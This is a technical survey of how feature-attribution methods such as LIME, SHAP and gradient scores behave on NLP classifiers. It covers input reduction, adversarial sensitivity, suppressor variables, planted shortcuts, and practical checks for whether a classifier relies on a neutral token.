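Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed how little of a text a classifier may need in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. They repeatedly removed the least important word for as long as the prediction stayed the same. They measured importance by the product of a word's gradient and embedding, and searched over several orders of removal to find the shortest remaining text.

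In one task, the model answered questions about a paragraph. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", but the model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, questions shrank to 2.3 words, and the second sentence of each SNLI pair to 1.5 words.

People could not do the same, and their F1 score on the questions fell from 81 to 32 after the reduction. Feng and colleagues also asked people to choose between a reduced question and a version with random words removed, and people chose each about equally often. So the remaining words were not simply good clues that an ordinary explanation had missed.

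This matters for SHAP because SHAP adds words to nearly empty texts. When "did" is added first, it gets a lot of credit if it produces the answer alone and the empty question does not, but little if the empty question also produces the answer. Feng and colleagues did not compute SHAP scores, so their experiment does not show which is the case.

Feng and colleagues describe the reduced texts as close to adversarial examples, because removing a word or two can turn a valid question into nonsense while the model remains confident. But these reductions remove whole words rather than taking small steps along an adversarial direction in the embedding space. Leftover weights don't seem to fully explain the results either, since a model with a different architecture made the same prediction as the original for 81 per cent of 150 reduced SNLI examples. The two models had probably learned similar shortcuts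 from the data.

As a remedy, they fine-tuned the models to be uncertain about reduced texts. The average length of reduced questions rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and people's F1 score on them rose from 32 to 52. The model's accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall. Random shortening did not produce this improvement.

Feng and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to overconfidence. Hase and colleagues later put more weight on the lack of training on such texts. One remedy trains the model to predict the original labels for masked copies, while the other trains it to be as uncertain as possible on the reduced texts.

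### Why an early comparison favoured gradient norms

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) compared several gradient methods with LIME, occlusion and a sampling version of Shapley values. The classifiers were BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network, which detects short patterns of neighbouring words. Each was trained on sentence pairs, film reviews and tweets. Gradient methods that score each word by a vector's length performed best overall, which seems to contradict Melamed and Caruana.

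The overall score averages five measures:

- agreement with words that people had marked as important
- how well the explanation predicts the classifier's confidence
- the loss of performance when mask tokens replace the top words
- whether networks with similar internal activations get similar explanations
- whether texts that produce similar activations get similar explanations

For BERT on film reviews, the gradient norm scored 0.69, LIME 0.60 and Shapley sampling 0.48, compared with 0.52 for random scores. For the LSTM on film reviews, the setting closest to the first example of Melamed and Caruana, the gradient norm scored 0.58 and Shapley sampling 0.61. LIME scored 0.23, below the 0.34 for random scores. These reviews averaged 835 tokens, so sampling noise may have been a problem for LIME. The LSTM was also a weak classifier, with an F1 score of 0.57.

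The most surprising result is that the methods that use a vector's length were among the best at finding the words people had marked. If adversarial directions dominated gradient norms, the norms should often highlight words that people consider unimportant. The off-subspace component may therefore have been small in these classifiers, or similar enough across words to leave the ranking mostly unchanged.

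Averaging the product of gradient and embedding over the dimensions did much worse, even though this score ignores gradient components orthogonal to the embedding. The product estimates the effect of moving an embedding to zero, which may poorly predict the effect of substituting a mask token, so the result does not contradict the theory for linear classifiers.

Zafar and colleagues found a different order of methods the following year. They replaced tokens with the unknown-word token, starting with the highest-ranked, until the prediction changed. For BERT on SST-2, this took 22 per cent of the tokens with Kernel SHAP, 50 per cent with the gradient norm and 61 per cent with random scores. The product of gradient and embedding was no better than random, at 62 per cent.

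Differences in how words were replaced may explain part of the reversal. Zafar and colleagues used the unknown-word token both to calculate SHAP scores and to test them, which gives SHAP an advantage. In the comparison by Atanasova and colleagues, occlusion replaced words with zeros but the faithfulness test replaced them with mask tokens, which may have put occlusion at a disadvantage.

Zafar and colleagues also fault SHAP for finding influential tokens in an untrained classifier. This seems too strict. A classifier with random top layers still computes a definite function of the text, so a faithful explanation should identify the tokens that change its output. The overlap between explanations of trained and untrained classifiers is a better measure of whether a method reflects training.

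Atanasova and colleagues trained LSTMs and convolutional networks from five seeds, starting with the same pretrained embeddings, which is close to the setup needed to test the initialization account. But their consistency measure mixes trained networks with random ones and tests only whether differences in explanations match differences in internal activations. It does not show how much a neutral word's score changes between trained networks.

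### Explanations before and after an adversarial attack

In *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, Manna and Sett (2024) changed texts just enough to flip a classifier's prediction and checked whether the explanations changed too. They argue that the classifier must have reached its two predictions in different ways, and that faithful explanations should show the difference.

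The word-level attack first ranks words by the effect of removing them, then replaces important ones with words of similar meaning until the prediction flips. A second attack changes characters, and a third changes details such as names, places and numbers. The attacks often succeeded against BERT. The word-level attack reduced BERT's accuracy on SST-2 from 92 to 11 per cent.

Manna and Sett measure the change in an explanation by

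$$d = \frac{1 - \tau}{2},$$

where $\tau$ is a rank correlation that can handle texts of different lengths. The distance is 0 if the ranking of words stays the same, 0.5 if the two rankings are unrelated and 1 if the ranking reverses. The table gives the results for BERT. The overall rank combines the three attacks on SST-2. AG News is a set of news articles in four classes.

| Method | Overall rank, SST-2 | Word attack, SST-2 | Changed names and numbers, SST-2 | Word attack, AG News |
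|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients × input | 1 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| LIME | 2 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Partition SHAP | 3 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Gradient × input | 4 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients, not multiplied | 5 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Plain gradient | 6 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.23 |

LIME and SHAP do well by this standard, but the test has a serious flaw. It uses explanations of the predicted class both before and after the attack, and the attack changes that class. With two classes, the probability of a negative review is 1 minus the probability of a positive one, so each word's LIME or SHAP score for "negative" is its score for "positive" with the sign reversed.

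Suppose a classifier labels a review positive, and three words in the review have scores of +0.5, +0.1 and −0.2. Changing a name elsewhere in the review flips the prediction without changing how these words affect the output. Their scores for the new class are −0.5, −0.1 and +0.2, so their ranking reverses and $d = 1$. A gradient norm has no sign and would give $d = 0$.

The results fit this explanation well. Changing a name or number alters little of the text but produces distances near 0.85 for LIME, SHAP and the two gradient methods that multiply by the input, compared with only 0.04 for the plain gradient. On AG News, which has four classes, the scores for the old and new class are not exact opposites, and the distances for LIME, SHAP and those two gradient methods are smaller. The ranking therefore seems to depend mainly on whether a method's scores are signed. Explaining the same class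 before and after the attack would avoid this.

Even a corrected version would not test for a bias toward adversarial directions. The attacks replace words or characters in real texts, but the bias depends on how the classifier responds when LIME or SHAP removes words. An explanation could change greatly under attack because it reflects how the classifier actually makes its predictions, or because the token that LIME or SHAP substitutes for removed words happens to make the classifier's output unstable.

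Manna and Sett also ranked the methods by older tests that remove words. When these tests were combined for BERT on SST-2, LIME ranked first, SHAP second and the plain gradient fourth. Such tests favour LIME and SHAP, which also remove words.

### Comparisons from 2026

More recent work still finds that explanation methods disagree. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) applies SHAP, LIME, occlusion and two gradient-based methods to a transformer that sorts medical abstracts into five categories without having been trained on that task. It compares the top 20 tokens from each method, using 1,000 abstracts per category.

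The methods agreed well in clearly defined categories, where the model was also accurate, and much less where the diagnosis was uncertain. Loncour and colleagues found a similar pattern across different seeds. Most methods should find the medical terms when a few of them decide the category, but when no term stands out, small differences in the methods and the replacements they use can determine the top tokens. Agreement does not show that the methods are right, because they could share a fault.

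*Learning to Explain* (2026) compares a new method with 13 existing ones, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. It measures how plausible each method's explanations are, not how faithful they are to the classifier, by checking how well the method's top words match those that people marked as important.

The table lists the comparisons in order of publication.

| Study | Model | Methods | Measure | Finding |
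|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Models for question answering and SNLI | Gradient × embedding | Length of the shortest text that keeps the prediction | Often one or two words, meaningless to people |
| Atanasova and colleagues | BERT, LSTM, convolutional network | LIME, Shapley sampling, occlusion, gradients | Average of five measures | Gradient methods using vector length best overall |
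| Zafar and colleagues | BERT, RoBERTa, distilled versions | Kernel SHAP, three gradient methods | Overlap of the top quarter of tokens | Two seeds: 65% for SHAP, 68% for gradient norms. Trained and untrained: 29% and 69% |
| Manna and Sett | BERT, DistilBERT | LIME, Partition SHAP, four gradient methods | Change in ranking after an attack | LIME and SHAP near the top, plain gradient last, largely because of signs |
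| Kamp and colleagues | BERT, ModernBERT | LIME, Partition SHAP, four gradient methods | Preference for positions and tokens with random labels | Position preference usually strongest for plain gradients |
| Loncour and colleagues | RoBERTa, CamemBERT (French) | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Correlation between seeds | Lower when a class has no distinctive word |
| Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues | DeBERTa-v3 | SHAP, LIME, occlusion, two gradient-based methods | Overlap of the top 20 tokens | Lower when the prediction is uncertain |

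## When the classifier does use the neutral word

A classifier may depend on a neutral word, even though that word looks like a mistake near the top of an explanation. This is hard to check on real data because nobody knows in advance which words a trained network relies on. In the cases below the answer is known, either from algebra or because researchers planted the clue.

### A useful word that is unrelated to the class

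A suppressor variable is a feature that carries no information about the class by itself but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature. In the simplest case, $x_1$ = signal + noise and $x_2$ = noise, so $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the signal exactly.

Suppose critics write "bloody" once if they dislike a film and once more if it is a horror film, where the word only describes what is on screen. "Vampire" occurs once in every horror review and nowhere else. Half the reviews in each class are about horror films. Let $x_1$ count "bloody" and $x_2$ count "vampire", and let a high score mean a negative review.

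| Review | "bloody" | "vampire" | $x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, other film | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive, horror film | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Negative, other film | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative, horror film | 2 | 1 | 1 |

"Vampire" alone predicts the class no better than chance, and "bloody" alone predicts it correctly at most 75 per cent of the time. Subtracting the "vampire" count from the "bloody" count always gives the right class, so the best linear classifier gives "vampire" a weight of −1.

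For the negative horror review, LIME and SHAP with deletion give "bloody" a total of +2 and "vampire" −1. The gradient has length 1 for each word. These scores are faithful, since deleting "vampire" from the positive horror review raises the output from 0 to 1 and flips the prediction to negative. The scores can't come from adversarial directions orthogonal to the data subspace, because the four kinds of review span both dimensions.

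Conditional Shapley values, which use only real texts, also show the effect. For the positive horror review, the output is 0 and the average output is 0.5. Knowing only that "bloody" occurs once, or only that "vampire" occurs, leaves the expected output at 0.5. Knowing both lowers it to 0, so each word gets −0.25.

### Which methods credit the suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out the scores for a more general version of this problem. The class is $z = \pm 1$, with $x_1 = z + \eta_1$ and $x_2 = \eta_2$. The two noise terms are normally distributed, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best classifier is linear, with weights

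$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\, c\, \frac{s_1}{s_2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c\, s_1/s_2)^2}}.$$

One of their figures uses $c = 0.8$, $s_1^2 = 0.8$ and $s_2^2 = 0.5$. These values give weights of 0.70 and −0.71, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude. The table applies their formulas to the same values.

| Method | Score of the suppressor |
|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.71 |
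| LIME | Proportional to −0.71 |
| SHAP, marginal version | −0.71 times $x_2$ |
| SHAP, conditional version | Depends on $x_1$ and $x_2$, usually not zero |
| Permutation importance (rise in squared error after shuffling the feature) | 0.51, against 1.91 for $x_1$ |
| Pixel flipping (rise in squared error after removing the feature) | 0.25, against 1.02 for $x_1$ |
| Pattern (covariance of the feature with the output) | 0 |
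| FIRM (variation of the average output with the feature) | 0 |
| Shapley values of the explained variance, from one model | 0 |

Integrated gradients also generally give the suppressor a nonzero score. By definition, this score is $w_2$ times the difference between the feature and its reference value. Wilming and colleagues' formula for the method contains squared feature values, which seems to be a mistake, though the result is still generally nonzero.

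Their result for LIME concerns numerical features with normally distributed noise. The linear formula derived earlier gives the same conclusion for word removal, because a suppressor word has a non-zero weight and removing it produces a non-zero displacement.

The methods in the last three rows use the statistics of the data as well as the model. The Shapley values of the explained variance are zero for the suppressor because $x_2$ itself is uncorrelated with the class. Pattern and FIRM give it zero because the best classifier removes all the noise that $x_1$ shares with $x_2$, which leaves its output unrelated to $x_2$. Other noise remains in the output unless the two noise terms are perfectly correlated. Pattern and FIRM can credit the suppressor if the classifier removes only part of the shared noise. In the film-review example, a classifier that computes $x_1 - 0.5\,x_2$ has higher outputs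 on horror reviews, so both methods would credit "vampire".

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports the same problem in simulations for LIME, SHAP and several other methods, but says its extent in practice is hard to estimate. In text, a genre word that helps to interpret an ambiguous adjective seems a likely case, but none of these experiments measures how often this happens.

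### Is the suppressor's score an error?

Wilming and colleagues call a feature important only if it has a statistical association with the class, so a neutral word doesn't qualify even when the classifier uses it. They argue that people assume such an association when an explanation highlights a feature. Someone who sees "vampire" marked as evidence for a positive review might conclude that critics like vampire films, which is false in the example. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that changing a suppressor can have no effect on the target in the real world, even though it changes the model's output.

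People debugging a classifier, however, need to know that deleting "vampire" flips a prediction, whether or not the word matters to critics. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) hold that LIME and SHAP would clearly be wrong to highlight features that the model ignores completely. That criticism does not apply here, because the classifier does use "vampire". *AttributionLab* (2023) warns against accepting an explanation because it shows the features people would have used themselves.

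The stricter definition also has a drawback. In the "Los Angeles" example, Pattern gives the ignored word "Angeles" as much credit as "Los", just as conditional Shapley values do.

Whether LIME and SHAP favour adversarial directions is a question about the classifier's behaviour, so the debugger's standard applies. By that standard, the score of −1 for "vampire" is correct, but it would be a mistake to read it as a fact about film reviews.

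### Shortcuts planted in training texts

A neutral word can also be a shortcut, a clue that predicts the label in the training data but has little to do with the task. For *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in SST-2, IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or harmless. They invented tokens that occur nowhere in the data, inserted them at random positions in copies of ordinary texts, and labelled each copy according to its tokens. The copies made each dataset 20 per cent larger.

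They used three types of shortcut:

- **Single token:** one token marks the first class and another marks the second.
- **Token in context:** the same two tokens determine the label only if a further token is present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

For the two shortcut types that use several tokens, they also put single shortcut tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels. This trained the networks not to treat one token alone as a sign of the label, and it made the tokens less unusual.

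BERT and LSTM classifiers trained on the mixture labelled at least 99.7 per cent of new shortcut texts correctly. Classifiers trained only on the original data were right half the time, so nothing else in these texts revealed the label. The table gives each method's precision, averaged over the three datasets. Precision is the share of a method's top one or two tokens that belong to the shortcut. LIME used 3,000 altered texts and the unknown-word token. Integrated gradients used a zero reference for the LSTM and the mask token as the reference for BERT.

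| Method | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, order | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Gradient × embedding | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

For BERT, the gradient norm finds nearly every shortcut, which seems inconsistent with the idea that adversarial directions generally dominate it. The LSTM results are mixed. On toxic comments, the gradient norm ranked the single-token shortcut first in only 37 per cent of texts, while LIME ranked it first in all of them. On IMDB, the setting closest to Melamed and Caruana's film-review example, the gradient norm also found the shortcut every time. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because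 of its residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. They did not test SHAP, and every figure comes from a single training run.

LIME does well on single tokens but misses about a quarter of the tokens in the longer shortcuts. The formula for word-presence rules implies that LIME would not miss them if the classifier checked only for the shortcut. But when LIME removes one token of a pair from a real classifier's input, the shortcut stops working and the classifier has to rely on the rest of the text. Ordinary words then affect the output, so LIME gives them some credit. The benchmark counts this credit as a mistake, although it is faithful to the classifier's outputs on the altered texts.

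The replacement affects LIME's precision here too. For BERT on SST-2 with a token in context, precision was 0.88 with the unknown-word token and 0.62 with the mask token. On average, deleting words gave lower precision than masking them. Bastings and colleagues think the unknown-word token does better because it appears during BERT's fine-tuning and the mask token never does. For ordered pairs on IMDB with BERT, raising the number of altered texts from 100 to 3,000 also improved LIME's precision, from 0.44 to 0.71.

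Real reviews contain similar shortcuts. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* cites two studies in which BERT classifiers trained on IMDB learned to ignore most of a review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". The Steven Seagal review that Melamed and Caruana explain ends with the rating "this one gets a 1". If their LSTM had learned to recognise ratings phrased like this, "gets" would be part of the clue and LIME would have been right to highlight it.

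### When "a" and "the" decide the label

Zhou and colleagues go further and make the original content useless for predicting the label. They assign new labels at random, then alter each input according to its new label, so any classifier that does much better than chance must be using the alteration.

They tested LIME, SHAP and gradients on photographs of birds altered by, for example, a watermark or a change in brightness. They trained 100 networks, 70 of which were more than 95 per cent accurate. An ideal method would put all of its score inside the altered region. SHAP came closest, with 69 per cent of its score inside regions that covered 40 per cent of the image on average. The methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when its absence was the clue.

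For text, they turned to models that produce their own explanations. They gave each beer review a random label, then changed every article in it to "the" if the label was positive and to "a" if it was negative. An LSTM with an attention layer reached over 97 per cent accuracy, so it must have relied on the articles, even though they are neutral words. Yet articles received only 8.6 per cent of the attention, barely more than their 7.9 per cent share of the words. An explanation that highlighted flavours and aromas would be wrong, even though it would look much better to a reader.

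In another version, only the articles in one half of each review depended on the label. The articles in the other half were also all "a" or all "the", but chosen at random. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0 per cent of the attention on average over 11 training runs, while the uninformative ones received about 12.6 per cent. Rationale models, which select some words and then classify the text from those words alone, did better. They selected almost only articles, though some were uninformative.

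This shows that attention weights can fail to reveal a neutral word that decides the label. It doesn't show how LIME or SHAP would perform on the same reviews, but that would be simple to test.

### Gender words and the rest of the sentence

*GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) tests LIME, Kernel SHAP and several gradient methods on text where the informative words are known. It uses 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia plot summaries of classic books, each written in a female, a male and a non-binary version. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Uncle". The classifier has to identify the version. One dataset changes all gendered words, while a harder one changes only those that refer to the subject of the sentence.

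Their measure, mass accuracy, is the share of the total importance that falls on the changed words:

$$\mathrm{MA} = \sum_{j} s_j h_j, \qquad \sum_j s_j = 1,$$

where $s_j \geq 0$ is the score of word $j$, and $h_j$ is 1 for a changed word and 0 for any other. A method can ignore some of the changed words without penalty, but it loses credit for everything it gives to the rest of the sentence.

Integrated gradients did best for all the BERT classifiers, and LIME and Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values) were also near the top. But most methods scored below 0.25 on the harder dataset and often only somewhat above 0.25 on the easier one. None of the methods matched a simple baseline that scores words by their covariance with the label, without using the classifier.

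An explanation can have a mass accuracy of only 0.25 and still rank the gendered words highest. Suppose a sentence has two gendered words with a score of 0.3 each and 18 other words with 0.1 each. Mass accuracy is then 0.6/2.4 = 0.25. Small scores spread over many other words lower mass accuracy as much as one large score on a wrong word with the same total.

Explanations improved most when Wilming and colleagues trained BERT's word embeddings along with the final classification layer. They were less accurate when the researchers trained only the classification layer, or when they fine-tuned the attention layers as well as the other two. Classification accuracy on the easier dataset was between 98.7 and 99.8 per cent in every case, so the differences do not simply reflect better classifiers. A small attention model trained only on these sentences gave much better explanations, and for this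 model gradient times embedding came close to the covariance baseline.

Wilming and colleagues attribute the difference to gender stereotypes that BERT learned in pretraining. If the classifier associates "kitchen" with women, the word can influence its output even though it occurs equally often in every version of the training sentences. Highlighting "kitchen" would count as an error by their standard, but it would be useful to someone debugging the model. They acknowledge that a developer cannot tell from the scores alone whether a highlight reveals a flaw in the model or an artefact of the data. Other features of pretrained embeddings could also lower mass accuracy, so the comparison does not establish that stereotypes are the cause.

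### Do LIME and SHAP reason backwards from the prediction?

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, claim that explanations can justify a prediction after the fact instead of describing how the model reached it. They call this explanatory inversion and measure it with the score

$$\mathrm{IS} = \sqrt{\frac{R^2 + (1-F)^2}{2}}.$$

$R$ is meant to capture how strongly a feature's score follows the model's output when the feature changes. $F$ measures faithfulness as the average change in output from removing a feature, weighted by the features' scores. A higher IS means more inversion.

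In the text experiment, a small BERT variant learned to label a sentence positive if it contained "apple" or "banana". At test time only, "peach" was inserted into 95 per cent of the positive sentences. On a scale of 0 to 100, this raised the inversion score from 60.9 to 70.8 for SHAP, from 62.3 to 68.0 for integrated gradients, and only from 58.0 to 58.5 for LIME. In a simple linear problem without text, the score was zero for most models and at most 1.9 for neural networks.

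This interpretation is doubtful because LIME and SHAP explain one text at a time, so they cannot use the fact that "peach" usually accompanies positive predictions in the test set. If SHAP gives "peach" a high score, the classifier's output must have changed when SHAP hid the word. This is quite plausible, because a pretrained model may treat "peach" much like "apple" and "banana". The score would then be faithful to a classifier that had learned a broader rule than intended.

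The measure also has problems. SHAP scores have to add up to the difference between two outputs, so they must change when the output changes, and it makes little sense to count this against SHAP. Tan and colleagues define $R$ so that a higher value means less inversion, but in their formula a higher value means more. In a sentence without "apple" or "banana", removing any single word should barely affect the output, so $F$ is close to zero even for a perfect explanation.

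Their proposed fix, Reproduce-by-Poking, changes a feature slightly several times without altering the prediction, and recalculates its score $a_j$ each time. If the score moves by $\delta_j$ on average, the method replaces it with

$$\tilde a_j = \frac{a_j}{1 + \lambda \delta_j}.$$

The experiments use three changes per feature and $\lambda = 0.1$. For scores between −1 and 1, $\delta_j$ is at most 2, so the fix can reduce a score by at most 17 per cent, which is far too little to remove a spurious highlight. The fix lowered SHAP's inversion score on the sentences with "peach" from 70.8 to 61.6. This seems a large improvement for such a mild correction, unless the scores ranged well beyond −1 to 1. Averaged over all data types, the fix reduced the rise caused by the spurious feature by 1.8 points.

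Score stability also doesn't settle whether an explanation is correct. A classifier's reliance on a planted shortcut would easily pass the stability test, which is the right result because the classifier does use the shortcut.

### Checking a canonical token

In the PowerShell example, LIME and SHAP highlighted placeholders that Melamed and Caruana counted as mistakes. A placeholder means nothing to a security analyst, but if it is more common in one class, a classifier can use it as a shortcut as easily as any planted token. Four checks help show whether a classifier relies on it.

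Counting how many scripts in each class contain the word can show whether it helps predict the class. Suppose the placeholder for a user name occurs in 30 per cent of harmless scripts and 10 per cent of malicious ones, and the classes are equally large. A script that contains it is then harmless with a probability of 75 per cent, and a classifier that used only the placeholder would be right 60 per cent of the time. Smaller differences need more data, since with 200 scripts per class, frequencies of 30 and 25 per cent could easily differ by chance.

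A classifier may use a neutral word even if it is equally common in both classes, because the word may work as a suppressor or as part of a combination. For example, "vampire" is equally common in both classes, but among reviews that contain "bloody" exactly once, it appears only in the positive ones. Repeating the count among texts that share another highlighted word can reveal this kind of use.

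One test is to swap the placeholder for another that fits the same place in a script and is about equally common in both classes. Both placeholders occur in training scripts, so a swap is much less likely than a mask token to produce an input unlike anything the classifier has seen. If the swap changes the output in the same direction across many scripts, the classifier responds to this particular placeholder. If only deletion or masking changes the output, the high score may come from the deletion or masking itself. The classifier could also be responding to the presence of any placeholder. Restoring ordinary user names, or inventing them if necessary, would test this.

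The simplest way to retrain the classifier without the placeholder is to merge all placeholders of one kind into a single token, or to remove them from both training and test scripts. If accuracy on held-out scripts falls, the placeholder carried useful information. The original classifier may have used it even if accuracy stays the same, because the new one could have found a different clue that works equally well. Zhou and colleagues raise this objection to tests that judge features by retraining. It helps to compare predictions on individual scripts as well as overall accuracy.

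They also recommend a dry run, in which one trains a model that is certain to use a known feature and checks whether the explanation identifies it. Here one could train a model on scripts in which an invented placeholder determines the label, then run LIME and SHAP on it with the settings intended for the real detector. If they fail to identify the invented placeholder, a low score for a real one is not good evidence that the detector doesn't use it.

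One check is to retrain the network from different random seeds, with the same embeddings, and compare the signed LIME and SHAP scores. Under the theory of leftover weights, errors from adversarial directions should be positive for some seeds and negative for others, while a learned shortcut should usually push the output in the same direction across seeds. If the signs were random, ten networks would all agree in one case out of 512. Agreement can also come from the ordinary meaning of the replacement or from a shared pretrained encoder, so this check is weak without the swap. Disagreement is ambiguous too, since two networks can learn different shortcuts from the same data.

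The table shows what to expect for each cause of a high score.

| Check | Shortcut | Suppressor | Adversarial direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count by class | Usually unequal | Equal overall, unequal among texts that share a related word | No particular pattern |
| Swap | Output changes | Output changes | Little change |
| Retrain without it | Accuracy may fall | Accuracy may fall | Accuracy stays the same |
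| Compare seeds | Mostly the same sign | Mostly the same sign | Sign varies |

Counting and swapping need no new training, and a swap takes only two runs of the classifier per script.
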